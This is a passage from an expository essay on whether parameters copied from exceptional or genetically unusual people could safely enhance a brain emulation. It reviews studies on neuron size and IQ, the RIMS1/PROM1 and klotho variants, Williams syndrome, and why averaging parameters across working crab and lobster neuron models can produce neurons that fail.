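Neurons are closer to what an engineer would edit, but researchers can rarely study living neurons from people whose intelligence they know. Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018) did so in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*. Surgeons in Amsterdam who operated on the temporal lobe for epilepsy or a tumour often had to remove a small block of apparently healthy cortex to reach the diseased tissue underneath. The team put the block in ice-cold fluid, began slicing it within 15 minutes, and recorded from single neurons. All 46 patients had taken a standard intelligence test, usually in the week before surgery.

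In 25 patients, the researchers traced the complete dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Patients with higher IQs had longer dendrites, with a correlation of 0.51. In 31 patients, they measured how fast a neuron's voltage rises when it fires. The first spike in a burst rose faster in patients with higher IQs (r = 0.41), and the correlation was slightly stronger for spikes that followed at 20 to 40 per second (r = 0.46). During rapid firing, the rise slowed to 74% of its initial speed in patients with IQs below 100, but only to 84% in those with IQs above 100.

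The researchers also suggested a way that longer dendrites might help. They built computer models of the 72 neurons they had traced and gave every model the same kinds of ion channel at the same densities. The models with longer dendrites fired more sharply. The largest could time their spikes to inputs that fluctuated 400 to 500 times a second, while the smallest could do so only up to about 200. This is close to a test of editing one parameter in an emulation, because the models differed only in shape. But the researchers tested only single neurons, and nobody knows how a whole cortex of faster neurons would behave.

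| Measure | Correlation with IQ | People | Share of variance | Points gained by copying from someone 45 points above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 0.24 | over 26,000 | 6% | 2.6 |
| Total dendrite length | 0.51 | 25 | 26% | 11.7 |
| Spike speed in rapid firing | 0.46 | 31 | 21% | 9.5 |

The estimated gain of 11.7 points from dendrites alone is large but uncertain, because it is based on only 25 people. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.75, which means copying could gain anywhere from about 1 point to about 25. Early estimates of this sort also tend to shrink. The first study to compare scans of healthy men's brains with their IQs reported the same correlation of 0.51, but the estimate is now 0.24, based on more than 26,000 people.

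The gains in the table can't be added together, because the measures overlap. In the Amsterdam tissue, neurons with longer dendrites also had spikes that slowed less during rapid firing, with a correlation of 0.55 across 21 cells. If dendrite length and spike speed were related that closely across people, together they would explain about 31% of the variance in IQ, rather than the 47% obtained by adding.

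The study's sample also limits its use for copying an exceptional thinker. The patients' IQs ranged from 62 to 125, and 34 of the 46 scored below 100, so predicting the neurons of someone with an IQ of 145 from these results would be extrapolation. Every patient also had a brain disorder, and 41 were taking epilepsy drugs, which can affect both neurons and test scores. Goriounova and colleagues argue that illness is unlikely to explain the results, because the cell measurements were unrelated to how long patients had been ill or how often they had seizures. But the patients' illness still makes the natural-range rule harder to apply, because some of the best data on living human neurons come from people the rule would exclude from its healthy sample.

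*Verbal and General IQ Associate with Supragranular Layer Thickness and Cell Properties*, a follow-up, found that people with higher general and verbal IQs had thicker cortex in the left temporal lobe, but not in the right. *Genes, neurons and cortical architecture supporting human cognitive ability*, a thesis that describes the same work, adds that the extra thickness was in layers 2 and 3 and that the neurons there were larger, more widely spaced and better at keeping their spikes fast. This strengthens the case somewhat, but it is not an independent replication, because it comes from the same university and extends the earlier study. In 1929, Oskar Vogt, whom the Soviet government had commissioned to study Lenin's brain, reported unusually many large neurons in its layer 3, but this is again evidence from one famous brain.

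### Whether high intelligence has a price

Even without knowing which parameters to copy, we can ask whether exceptional thinkers are healthy. If great ability usually came with illness, an engineer who matched that ability in an emulation might reproduce the illness too.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, has followed several thousand people from about age 13. They qualified by scoring highly on a university entrance test designed for much older students. Of 320 participants whose scores placed them in about the top 1 in 10,000 children, or 3.7 SD above average, 44% had a doctorate by age 38. About 1,600 participants surveyed at around age 50 had higher psychological well-being, on average, than national samples.

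However, Ruth Karpinski and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,715 American members of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test, and found high rates of reported illness. About 27% said they had a diagnosed mood disorder, such as depression, and 20% an anxiety disorder, compared with roughly 10% for each in the country as a whole. Members also reported more allergies, asthma and autoimmune disease. Karpinski's team suggested that very intelligent people become ill because they react more intensely to their surroundings, in both mind and body.

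Camille Williams and colleagues (2022) then looked for the same pattern in UK Biobank, a medical database of about half a million British volunteers. They compared 16,137 people who scored at least 2 SD above the volunteers' average with about 236,000 who scored closer to the average. The high scorers had about 30% lower odds of generalised anxiety and of post-traumatic stress disorder. The team found no difference in the other psychiatric disorders. The high scorers had somewhat more allergies, so that part of the Mensa result may be real.

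The way people entered each sample can probably explain most of the disagreement. Besides being intelligent, the Mensa members surveyed had taken a test, applied, paid a subscription and answered a questionnaire about health. Many people learn their IQ only because a psychologist tested them when they were having difficulties, and lonely people have more reason than others to join a society.

Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 highly intelligent people have had a mood disorder. If 3% of those 1,000 join Mensa and answer the survey, but only 1% of the other 9,000 do, the respondents will include 30 people who have had a disorder and 90 who have not. The rate among respondents will be 25%, although the true rate is 10%. A threefold difference in willingness to take part is enough to produce roughly the Mensa figure, even if intelligence has no effect on mood.

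UK Biobank has its own bias, since only about 1 in 20 of the people invited took part, and they were healthier than average. But the high scorers and the other volunteers were recruited in the same way, so this bias could hide a disadvantage of high ability only if it affected the two groups differently. The test is a greater limitation. Some volunteers spent only a couple of minutes on the reasoning questions, so many of the high scorers were probably lucky, and few would have been exceptional thinkers. The Johns Hopkins study covers people with much more extreme ability and chose them before anyone could know how healthy they would be as adults, although those whose lives have gone badly may be less willing to answer its surveys.

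The better samples show no sign that high ability does much harm to mental health, at least up to about 2 SD above the mean and probably beyond. This is fairly good news for the natural-range rule, because it means high ability and good health often occur in the same person.

### Fewer faults

Clever people might be healthier on average because less has gone wrong in their brains. Grace (2015) argues similarly in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that the smartest people may just be "better instantiations of the same design" that everyone has. She was answering the claim that machines will pass from the level of a dull person to that of a genius almost at once, because the brains of the two are nearly identical.

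Her analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, but some go hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. If a slow one has a broken fuel tank, a mechanic can fix it in an afternoon, because almost all the work of designing a fast car has already been done. Comparing it with a fast car would show the mechanic what to fix, but not how to build a car faster than the best one in the yard.

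In people, the broken parts could be harmful mutations. New ones arise in every generation, and natural selection gradually removes them. If a harmful variant of a gene arises at a rate u per generation, and having one copy reduces a person's number of descendants by a fraction s, the variant's frequency settles at about u/s. With u at 1 in 100,000 and s at 1%, 1 in 1,000 copies of the gene would be faulty. Suppose 5,000 genes matter for intelligence. Everyone has two copies of each, so the average person would carry 10 faulty copies, and some people would carry 5 and others 15. This variation would persist however easy or hard it was to improve on the basic design, so Grace thinks the spread of human intelligence is weak evidence of how hard such improvement is.

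If exceptional ability comes from having fewer faults, copying an exceptional thinker would help repair an emulation but would not show how to improve it once it had no faults left. How much repair could raise intelligence depends on the number of faults. If people carry m faults on average, each fault lowers intelligence by the same amount, and nothing else affects it, then the SD of intelligence equals the effect of √m faults. A person with no faults would therefore be √m SD above average.

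If people carry 10 faults on average, a faultless person would be about 3.2 SD above average, and about 1 person in 22,000 would be faultless. Repairing every fault would therefore only raise someone to a level that hundreds of thousands of people have already reached. But if each fault were milder, with s at 0.1%, the average person would carry 100 faults, and a faultless person would be 10 SD above average, higher than anyone who has ever lived. An engineer could then produce a mind far outside the human range by replacing each faulty variant with the version that most people have. The actual ceiling would be lower, because upbringing and common gene variants also affect intelligence, and the effects of so many repairs might not add up.

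How much of the variation comes from faults is uncertain. The children of first cousins score slightly lower on average in intelligence tests, which fits the mutation explanation, since they are more likely to inherit the same faulty variant from both parents. The better health of high scorers in UK Biobank also fits, although safer jobs and more money may have contributed. Some gene variants don't look like faults, because they seem to improve one trait and damage another. Grace claims only that the mutation explanation is plausible enough to weaken conclusions drawn from the human range.

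Repairing an emulation would also be harder than repairing a gene. An emulation has no working genome unless its makers put one in. A faulty gene may have acted before birth, for example by sending some neurons to the wrong place. The scan would record only the result, spread over perhaps billions of synapses, and the engineer would have to work out how that brain would have grown without the fault. Another person's brain would be of limited help because it would have different memories and faults.

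### Ability and character

Even if an emulation perfectly matched an exceptional thinker's ability, that would not determine its values. Noether and Shockley were both brilliant but had very different characters, and large studies of personality suggest that such differences are normal. Intelligence has almost no correlation with agreeableness, the trait that covers kindness and cooperation, so very clever people should vary in kindness about as much as everyone else. People with higher intelligence test scores commit fewer crimes on average, but this may be partly because they have more to lose and better ways of getting what they want. Neither reason necessarily applies to an emulation.

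Scanning a kind person would do more for an emulation's character than scanning a brilliant one, but copying parameters from someone else's brain could undo that benefit. Nobody yet knows which features of a mathematician's brain make her good at mathematics, or which make her patient or cruel. An engineer who copied a large share of her parameters to reproduce her mathematical ability would probably copy some of her temperament too.

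## Human gene variants that raise one ability and harm another

An engineer who copied many parameters at once could not easily tell what each one did. A few families and patients come closer to a controlled experiment, because they have a known change in one gene, or in one short stretch of a chromosome, along with an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses. These changes occur in living people, so they help to show whether a value found in nature is safe to copy.

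### The CORD7 family

In 1998, eye specialists described a British family in which eight people over four generations had cone-rod dystrophy, a disease of the light-sensing cells in the retina. Their sight began to fail between the ages of 20 and 40. Geneticists named the disease CORD7, traced it to chromosome 6, and later attributed it to a mutation in *RIMS1*, a gene on that chromosome. The gene's protein helps synapses release transmitter, the chemical that carries a signal from one neuron to the next.

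Synapses in the brain use the same protein, and mice without it learn very poorly. In *Genetic enhancement of cognition in a kindred with cone–rod dystrophy*, Sisodiya, Thompson and colleagues (2007) therefore gave eight affected and seven unaffected members of the family tests that need no eyesight. The affected members did better in several areas. The most careful comparison was between five affected people and four of their unaffected siblings. Chance alone would produce an overall difference at least as large as the one found about 6 times in 1,000 (p = 0.006). Verbal IQ and digit span also differed significantly, but memory for a story did not.

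The sample is tiny, and the affected members were older on average (54 versus 41). The researchers argue that age should have put the affected group at a disadvantage. That is probably true for memory, but vocabulary often keeps growing into late middle age.

An emulation seemed able to benefit from a mutation that raises verbal ability but causes blindness. It could receive camera images through a simulated optic nerve, so its makers could leave out the retina and perhaps keep the verbal gain. The blindness also seemed to explain why evolution had not already spread the mutation.

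The engineer would still need to know what the mutation does to a synapse. Paul and colleagues made the corresponding change in fruit flies (*The human cognition-enhancing CORD7 mutation increases active zone number and synaptic release*, 2022). The altered synapses had more release sites and more transmitter packets ready for use, and they released transmitter more efficiently. Paul's team suggests that a similar change could contribute to the family's high scores, although more efficient synapses in flies are only weak evidence about the cause of high verbal IQ in people.

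The average strength of a synapse's signal is roughly

n × p × q,

where n is the number of packets ready for release, p is the probability that each is released when the neuron fires, and q is the effect of one packet on the next neuron. The fly brain model that Shiu and Asis used has a single strength in place of all three. That simplification would matter here, because raising n and raising p have different effects when a neuron fires several times in quick succession. Suppose the synapse has no time to replace its packets. If n doubles, every signal doubles. If p doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the first signal doubles too, but it uses up more of the stock, so the second signal grows by only 50% and the third by about 13%. An engineer who simply doubled the strength of each synapse might therefore miss whatever helps the family, if the mutation helps them at all.

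### The wrong gene

Since 2022 there has been little reason to think that *RIMS1* caused the blindness. In *Dominant Cone Rod Dystrophy, Previously Assigned to a Missense Variant in RIMS1*, Martin-Gutierrez, Schiff and colleagues (2022) sequenced the whole genomes of four family members and found a second mutation, in a gene on chromosome 4 called *PROM1*. Light-sensing cells need this gene to build the stacks of membrane that hold their pigment. All nine affected relatives whom the team could test had the *PROM1* mutation, as did 27 other patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London who had much the same disease.

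The *RIMS1* mutation, however, is too common to be a reliable cause of blindness. The highest frequency that Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues report for Europeans implies about 1 carrier in 3,800 people. One relative also had a similar eye disease without carrying the mutation. The geneticists who first linked *RIMS1* to blindness had found no carriers among 115 unrelated people, but at that frequency they would almost certainly have found none whether or not the mutation was harmful.

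Their other evidence had looked much stronger. The pattern of inheritance in the family was about 4,000 times more likely if the disease gene lay in that part of chromosome 6 than if it lay elsewhere. Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues looked for a physical join between chromosomes 4 and 6 that would have caused the two mutations to be inherited together. They found none, so the affected relatives seem to have inherited both by coincidence.

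If so, a person could have the *RIMS1* mutation and keep their sight. But the source of the verbal gain is now uncertain as well, because the affected relatives differed from the others in both genes and in their eyesight. Wright, Rodriguez-Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Learning and Memory in Patients with CRB1 Retinopathy*, write that either gene, or both, could be responsible. The right edit to an emulation depends on which it is:

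| Possible source of the gain | Evidence | What an engineer would have to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| *RIMS1* | More efficient synapses in flies | The change in transmitter release |
| *PROM1* | Mixed memory scores in two other families with the mutation | Perhaps the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus, a region needed for memory |
| Loss of sight | High verbal scores in people with other inherited eye diseases | Years of adjustment to blindness |

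The evidence for *PROM1* is weak. In one of the two other families, three of four affected people had average to superior verbal recall. In the other, one of two affected people learned verbal material poorly.

Loss of sight could more plausibly explain the CORD7 relatives' advantage. Wright and colleagues tested 21 people with eye disease caused by another gene, *CRB1*, and 42 with other inherited eye conditions. Both groups had higher verbal IQs than the sighted people used to standardise the tests. However, the study could not allow for education, and most of these patients had lost their sight in childhood, when the brain adapts more readily. The CORD7 relatives lost theirs as adults, and Sisodiya and colleagues compared them with their own siblings, so blindness probably explains less of their advantage.

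A large database could help settle the question. About 250,000 of the UK Biobank volunteers in the earlier comparison had usable test scores. If 1 in 3,800 has the *RIMS1* mutation, about 67 of them are carriers, most of whom should have normal sight and no *PROM1* mutation. IQ scores have an SD of 15 points, so the average for 67 people is accurate to within about 4 points, and a gain of 10 points should be detectable even with a short test.

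The natural-range rule now leads to a different result than it did before 2022. When doctors believed that the mutation caused blindness, its carriers did not belong in a healthy sample, but many of them probably do now. That makes the mutation more likely to be safe, but it is not evidence that stronger transmitter release is safe in general. Other changes to the same gene, *RIMS1*, appear harmful. SFARI's *Human Gene Module*, a database of autism genetics, rates it as a high-confidence autism gene, partly because unrelated autistic people have new mutations that disrupt it.

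Nobody knows what two copies of the CORD7 mutation would do to a person. Even at the mutation's highest reported frequency, only about 1 person in 57 million should have two copies. Researchers can study the effect of a second copy only in much more common variants.

### Klotho and the second copy

Klotho is a protein made mainly in the kidney and brain. Mice that lack it show signs of old age and die by about two months, while mice with extra klotho live longer. Roughly 20–25% of people of European descent have one copy of KL-VS, a variant of the klotho gene, and 1–2% have two copies.

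*Life extension factor klotho enhances cognition* (Dubal and colleagues, 2014) linked one copy of the variant to better thinking. Alzforum's *Longevity Gene Boosts Brainpower, Even in the Young* describes the sample of 718 cognitively healthy people aged 52 to 85, from three groups of volunteers. The 188 people with one copy had 10 to 20% more klotho in their blood than people with none, and they did better on tests of memory, language and other abilities. With groups of these sizes, a difference must be at least about 0.17 SD, or 2.5 IQ points, to be statistically significant. Mice engineered to make extra klotho also learned better, and their synapses strengthened more after repeated activity.

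About 20 of the volunteers had two copies, and Dubal's team left them out because there were so few. Most of the evidence that two copies are harmful comes from earlier research, which associated them with a shorter life. One copy raises the level of klotho in the blood but two copies do not, according to *KL-VS heterozygosity is associated with lower amyloid-dependent tau accumulation and memory impairment*.

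Suppose this pattern is real, so that one copy helps and two copies harm. A researcher who had studied only people with no copies or one copy might extrapolate additively and wrongly predict that a second copy would double the benefit. A researcher who had studied only people with no copies or two copies might interpolate and wrongly predict that one copy would be mildly harmful. The second error is more worrying for the natural-range rule, because one copy lies halfway between two cases the researcher had already observed.

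The rule would also allow two copies, even if they shorten life, because the 20 volunteers who had them were cognitively healthy in middle or old age. A range shows only that some people do well with a value. Detecting a raised risk would require knowing how many others with the same value became ill or died.

Dubal's sample allows a rough check of this. KL-VS made up about 16% of the volunteers' klotho genes. If people inherit their two copies independently, and two copies do not affect who survives to join the study, the expected number of volunteers with two is

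718 × 0.16² ≈ 18.

The actual number was about 20, so there is no sign of missing people. But with numbers this small, a third of the people with two copies could be missing without anyone noticing.

The benefit of one copy is in doubt. *Klotho KL-VS haplotype does not improve cognition in a population-based sample* (2021) found no such benefit in people aged 55 to 87. *Impact of APOE, Klotho, and sex on cognitive decline with aging* (2025) also found no benefit, and no difference in grey matter volume.

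KL-VS may matter more to people at high risk of Alzheimer's disease. Alzforum's *Klotho Variant Cuts ApoE4's Alzheimer Risk by a Third* reports that Michael Belloy's team at Stanford analyzed 22 groups of volunteers. Among cognitively normal people with the ε4 variant of the apolipoprotein E gene, those with one copy of KL-VS were 35% less likely to develop dementia or milder impairment. The 2025 study found no such protection in people with two copies of ε4, so it is still unclear whether KL-VS helps people at high risk.

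If KL-VS works mainly by protecting people from Alzheimer's disease, copying its effect would do little for an emulation, which would not develop the disease unless its makers had modelled the processes that cause it. If KL-VS works by strengthening synapses, the makers could try to imitate that directly. In either case, the emulation would have no working genome to edit and no kidneys, which produce some of the protein, so its makers would have to represent the protein's effects.

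### Two changes that people inherit together

KL-VS also shows why combinations matter, even inside one gene. It consists of six small differences in DNA that people always inherit together, and two of them change the protein. *Exploiting the neuroprotective effects of α-klotho* describes an experiment in which researchers put each change into human cells separately. The first, F352V, cut the amount of klotho that the cells released to a sixth of normal. The second, C370S, raised it to 2.9 times normal. If the two effects simply multiplied, both changes together would leave the cells releasing about half the normal amount:

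1/6 × 2.9 ≈ 0.48.

Instead, cells with both released 1.6 times the normal amount.

About a quarter of people have F352V, and nearly all of them are presumably fine, so an engineer who checked each change separately would find F352V inside the single-parameter range. But those people all have C370S too, and F352V without C370S is outside the joint range. Copying F352V alone could sharply reduce klotho, even though the variant with both changes raises it.

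C370S alone raised release more than the natural pair did, but the experiment used laboratory cells that are not neurons, and releasing more of the protein does not necessarily improve thinking. People who inherit both changes provide no evidence about what C370S would do alone.

### Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome involves a much larger genetic change. People with it usually lack one of their two copies of a stretch of chromosome 7 about 1.5 million DNA letters long, with some 26 genes. The syndrome affects about 1 newborn in 7,500. Many have heart defects, and most have mild to moderate intellectual disability. People with the syndrome are unusually eager for company but often have trouble keeping friends, as *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective* describes.

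People with Williams-Beuren syndrome tend to be good at language, recognising faces and music compared with their other abilities, and poor at spatial tasks. Their language is often no better than other people's, but it stands out because so much else is impaired. They are clearly more sociable than most people and less afraid of strangers, which isn't entirely an advantage. *A Role for Transcription Factor GTF2IRD2 in Executive Function in Williams-Beuren Syndrome* notes that they recognise emotions fairly well but have difficulty working out what others think. An engineer who made an emulation friendlier to improve its character might also make it easy for strangers to exploit.

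In *The Symbolic Species*, the anthropologist Terrence Deacon explains the syndrome partly by an imbalance between the frontal lobes, which are largely spared, and the back of the cortex, which is smaller. He suggests that the signals with too much influence include those that direct attention to people and speech. A child who constantly attends to speech would also get a lot of practice at it.

The idea is about a ratio. If the back of the cortex shrinks by 15% and the front stays the same, the ratio of front to back rises by

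1/0.85 − 1 ≈ 18%.

Enlarging the frontal lobes of an ordinary brain by 18% would produce the same ratio. On Deacon's account, an engineer who did this to make an emulation cleverer might also make it indiscriminately friendly.

Brain scans support the anatomical part of this account. *Regional Brain Differences in Cortical Thickness, Surface Area and Subcortical Volume* cites studies that found that people with Williams syndrome have smaller brains overall and a higher ratio of frontal to posterior volume. But these findings do not show that the ratio causes the behaviour.

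Deacon thinks the frontal lobes have too much influence, but more recent explanations suggest they have too little control. According to *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces*, one leading account is that the frontal lobes fail to restrain the desire to approach people. A competing account attributes the sociability to the amygdala, a region involved in detecting threats. Both could be partly right, because studies have found abnormalities in the circuits that connect the amygdala to the frontal cortex. Practice might explain fluent speech, but it does not readily explain why a child would approach a stranger without fear.

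Genetic studies also fit poorly with an explanation based on one ratio. *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i* reports that deleting just one gene from the Williams region made mice unusually sociable. Duplicating the gene did not make mice less sociable, so increasing the dose did not simply reverse the effect of reducing it. *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* notes that the human version of this gene and a neighbouring one have been linked to sociability in the general population.

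Some people lack only part of the usual stretch of chromosome. *Mapping Genetically Controlled Neural Circuits of Social Behavior and Visuo-Motor Integration* compared eight of them with typical patients. The results suggested that the same two genes are a cause of poor spatial ability, and that a different group of genes is a cause of the readiness to approach people. This partly conflicts with the mouse results, and eight people are too few to settle which is right. But if genes can affect spatial ability and sociability separately, a shrunken back of the cortex is unlikely to explain both.

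Deacon's proposal may still be partly right. But Williams syndrome is only weak evidence that enlarging a healthy brain's frontal lobes would make someone hypersocial. People with the syndrome have lacked one copy of about 26 genes since conception, which could affect the wiring and chemistry of the whole brain. An emulation of a healthy brain with enlarged frontal lobes would not have developed with this deletion, though it might have other problems.

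The syndrome is better evidence against checking an emulation one region at a time. A brain 10% lighter than the average man's is about 1.2 SD below average, well inside the healthy range, and many healthy people have frontal lobes of ordinary size. An engineer who compared each region's size with its healthy range might therefore approve a brain with Williams proportions. An engineer who thought to check the ratio of front to back could find the problem. But if the trouble lies in the connections between the amygdala and the frontal cortex, even a complete set of size measurements could miss it.

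## Crab neuron models in which the average of working cells does not work

A model of one neuron has few enough parameters for researchers to vary them all together and see which combinations work. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) did this with a model neuron based on those in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells that drives the stomach muscles. Biologists like this ganglion because they can find the same neuron in every crab and know how it should fire.

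The parameters are conductances, which measure how easily current passes through one kind of ion channel. A cell with more of those channels has a higher conductance. The team measured three potassium conductances in the same neuron in 22 dissected ganglia. The largest value of each was 2.9 to 4.0 times the smallest, although this neuron has a characteristic firing pattern in every crab.

A modeller with measurements like these would usually set each parameter to its average. To test this practice, the team needed cells in which they knew every conductance, so they built 2,000 model neurons on a computer. Each had five adjustable conductances (one for sodium, one for calcium and three for potassium), and the team drew each value independently at random. Some of the neurons stayed silent and some fired steadily. Others fired in bursts, in which the voltage rises slowly, the neuron fires one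 or more spikes at the top, and the voltage falls again.

In 164 models, each burst had exactly one spike. Golowasch and colleagues treated these models as if they were recordings of one kind of healthy neuron from 164 crabs. They built a new model using the average of each conductance, and it fired three spikes per burst.

Most models near the average also failed. The team drew 500 more models from within 1 SD of the average, in a region that allowed for correlations between the conductances, and only 28% of them fired one spike per burst. Only 8% of the original random draws did, so models near the average were more likely to work.

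### The L-shaped region

Two of the five conductances explain nearly all of this. Sodium current starts each spike, and current through a potassium channel called the delayed rectifier ends it by bringing the voltage back down. A neuron fires only one spike per burst unless it has enough potassium current to recover from the first spike and enough sodium current to start a second.

| Model neuron | Sodium conductance (mS/cm²) | Delayed-rectifier conductance (mS/cm²) | Spikes per burst |
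|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| C | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 one-spike neurons | 283 | 38 | 3 |

Neuron A has high sodium conductance and low potassium conductance, C has the reverse, and B is low in both. On a graph with sodium along the bottom and potassium up the side, the one-spike neurons form an L. Neurons in the horizontal arm have low potassium and almost any level of sodium, while those in the vertical arm have low sodium. The neurons that fire several spikes lie between the arms. The average of the one-spike neurons also falls there, because neurons like A raise its sodium and neurons like C raise its potassium.

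The midpoint between A and C has a sodium conductance of 225 and a potassium conductance of 60. One model in the study had nearly the same values (229 and 60.2) and fired two spikes per burst, though its other three conductances differed from those of A and C.

Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring several conductances in the same cell and plotting them against each other, which makes the L shape obvious. Measuring one conductance at a time would not reveal it, because among the 164 neurons, low values of both sodium and potassium conductance are the most common and higher values are progressively rarer, with no gap to suggest two separate groups. Averages, SDs and correlations do not reveal it either, because they describe the points as if they formed an oval cloud.

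### What the natural-range rule would have approved

The average neuron lies inside every single-parameter range, since an average always falls between the lowest and highest values. It also lies inside the convex hull, which contains every average of the observed points. Its distance from the centre of the population, on the measure used earlier for height and weight, is zero. It therefore passes the natural-range rule on two of the three readings of "inside the range" and fails only on the joint range.

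This result is a clear but modest counterexample to the idea that interpolation is safe. A neuron that fires three spikes instead of one is still active, and some circuits might tolerate the difference. The study tested only whether a neuron did one particular job, and nobody knows how repeating the same mistake throughout a cortex would affect someone's thinking.

The L shape also makes the order of edits important. Suppose an engineer wants to turn neuron A into neuron C, which also works and has the same calcium and other potassium conductances. Lowering the sodium first keeps the neuron working throughout, because it takes the neuron to B, and raising the potassium then takes it along the other arm of the L to C. Raising the potassium first would take it to 400 and 100, where both conductances are high and the neuron would probably fire several spikes. Changing both together in small,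 equal steps would probably also make it fire several spikes for at least part of the way.

In the same study, averaging did work for neurons that fired two or more spikes per burst. When Golowasch and colleagues averaged all the neurons that fired a given number of spikes, the resulting neuron fired that number too. Neurons that fire several spikes need both conductances to be high enough, so each group fills a block with no corner missing, and its average falls inside the block. The team acknowledges that averaged parameters often work well for modellers, and says it does not know how often averaging fails in complex systems.

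Even occasional failures could matter in a system with many parameters. Suppose a neuron's behaviour depends on ten separate pairs of conductances like this one, that working neurons divide evenly between the two arms of each L, and that averaging neurons from different arms always fails. The average of two working neurons then works only if both lie in the same arm for every pair, which has a probability of

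(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000.

A brain can lose many single neurons without much harm if the failures are scattered. But an engineer who set one channel's density to an average value throughout a whole class of neurons could make them all fail in the same way.

The problem could arise before anyone tries to enhance the emulation. A wiring map lacks many of the values an emulation needs, so the makers would have to fill them in from measurements of other cells, probably averages. The baseline emulation could then contain neurons that would not work in any living person. Modellers already adjust parameters by hand until a model behaves properly, and Golowasch and colleagues suggest that some of this adjustment may correct for problems caused by averaging rather than measurement errors.

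### Many working combinations and many more failures

Other cells and circuits, like the crab neuron, can work with very different parameters. Biologists use the term *degeneracy* when different sets of components produce much the same behaviour. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied it on a large scale in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*. They modelled the circuit in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion that produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order to drive the muscles at the stomach's exit.

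The team chose five or six versions of each neuron, which gave 150 combinations, and tried five or six strengths for each of seven synapses, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving neuron. They simulated all 20,250,000 circuits. About 20% produced bursts in the right order. The team then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features were within 2 SD of the lobsters' average.

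All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among these successful circuits. Six of the seven synapses could have any of the strengths tested, including zero, if the rest of the circuit suited them. The seventh had to be weak in nearly every case. Checking a single synapse on its own would therefore reveal almost nothing, unless it was the seventh.

Later teams ran similar searches on models of mammalian neurons. *Degeneracy in the emergence of spike-triggered average of hippocampal pyramidal neurons* (Jain and Narayanan, 2020) varied 14 parameters of a hippocampal neuron and required each model to match 12 measurements, such as firing rate and response to different input frequencies. *Disparate forms of heterogeneities and interactions among them drive channel decorrelation* (Mishra and Narayanan, 2018) varied 40 parameters of a granule cell, a small neuron in the dentate gyrus, which passes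 signals into the hippocampus, and required each model to match nine measurements.

| Study | What the team modelled | Models built | Models that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golowasch and colleagues | Crab neuron firing one spike per burst | 2,000 | 164 | 8.2% |
| Prinz and colleagues | Three-neuron lobster circuit | 20,250,000 | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| Jain and Narayanan | Hippocampal neuron | 5,000 | 72 | 1.4% |
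| Mishra and Narayanan | Dentate granule cell | 20,000 | 126 | 0.6% |

The figures in the last column depend on the ranges the modellers chose and the strictness of their tests, so they shouldn't be read as the chance that a new combination fails in a real brain. Wider ranges generally let in more bad combinations. Jain and Narayanan, for instance, let most parameters vary from half to twice their values in a hand-tuned model. That model passed every test, so much narrower ranges around it would probably have given a far higher share of successes. In the lobster study, adding the 15 features to the tests cut the share of successes from 20% to 2.2%, although the circuits were the same.

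Among the 72 hippocampal models that passed, each parameter took values across its entire range, and 88 of the 91 pairs of parameters were only weakly correlated. Even so, an engineer could not rely on choosing each parameter separately, because more than 98% of the models made that way failed. Success may depend on several parameters at once. It may also depend on relationships like the L, which a correlation coefficient describes badly.

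Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show that real circuits have widely varying parameters. The objection is fair, since a simulation can show that a combination of parameters would work, but not that any lobster has it. But measurements support part of the conclusion that real circuits vary widely. Many of the parameters that matter in this ganglion vary two- to sixfold, according to Marder (2018) in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*.

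Living neurons may still use only a small part of the possible combinations. Jedlicka, Bird and Cuntz (2022), in *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy*, argue that evolution probably removed combinations that work but waste energy. If they are right, some combinations outside the joint range are absent from nature for a reason that hardly matters to an emulation, which spends no metabolic energy on simulated ions. But a map of natural combinations would not distinguish those missing because they waste energy from those missing because they fail.

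### How living cells find combinations that work

If parameters varied as independently in animals as in these simulations, most crabs presumably could not digest their food. They avoid this partly through compensation, in which a cell adjusts some of its parameters when others differ.

One sign of this is that channel levels in living neurons tend to rise and fall together. In *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* (2009), Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues measured messenger RNA, the gene copies from which cells make proteins, for eight kinds of ion channel in neurons that drive the crab's heart. The levels varied three- to ninefold, but the levels for many pairs of channels were correlated. The review *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* describes two connected neurons in the stomatogastric ganglion whose messenger RNA levels for one channel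 varied three- to fourfold across crabs but closely matched within each crab.

A simple form of feedback could produce such correlations. Calcium enters a neuron when it is active, so the average calcium level C is a record of recent activity. Suppose the cell has a target level C*, and changes each conductance gᵢ at a rate proportional to the difference:

dgᵢ/dt = kᵢ × (C* − C).

The constant kᵢ sets how quickly the cell adjusts channel i. Because the same difference drives every channel, any two conductances change in a fixed proportion, k₁ to k₂. Cells that start with very few channels therefore end up near the line g₁/g₂ = k₁/k₂, even if differences between the cells make them stop at different points along it. *Correlations in ion channel expression emerge from homeostatic tuning rules* confirmed in simulations of general model neurons that feedback from activity to channel production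 can create such correlations.

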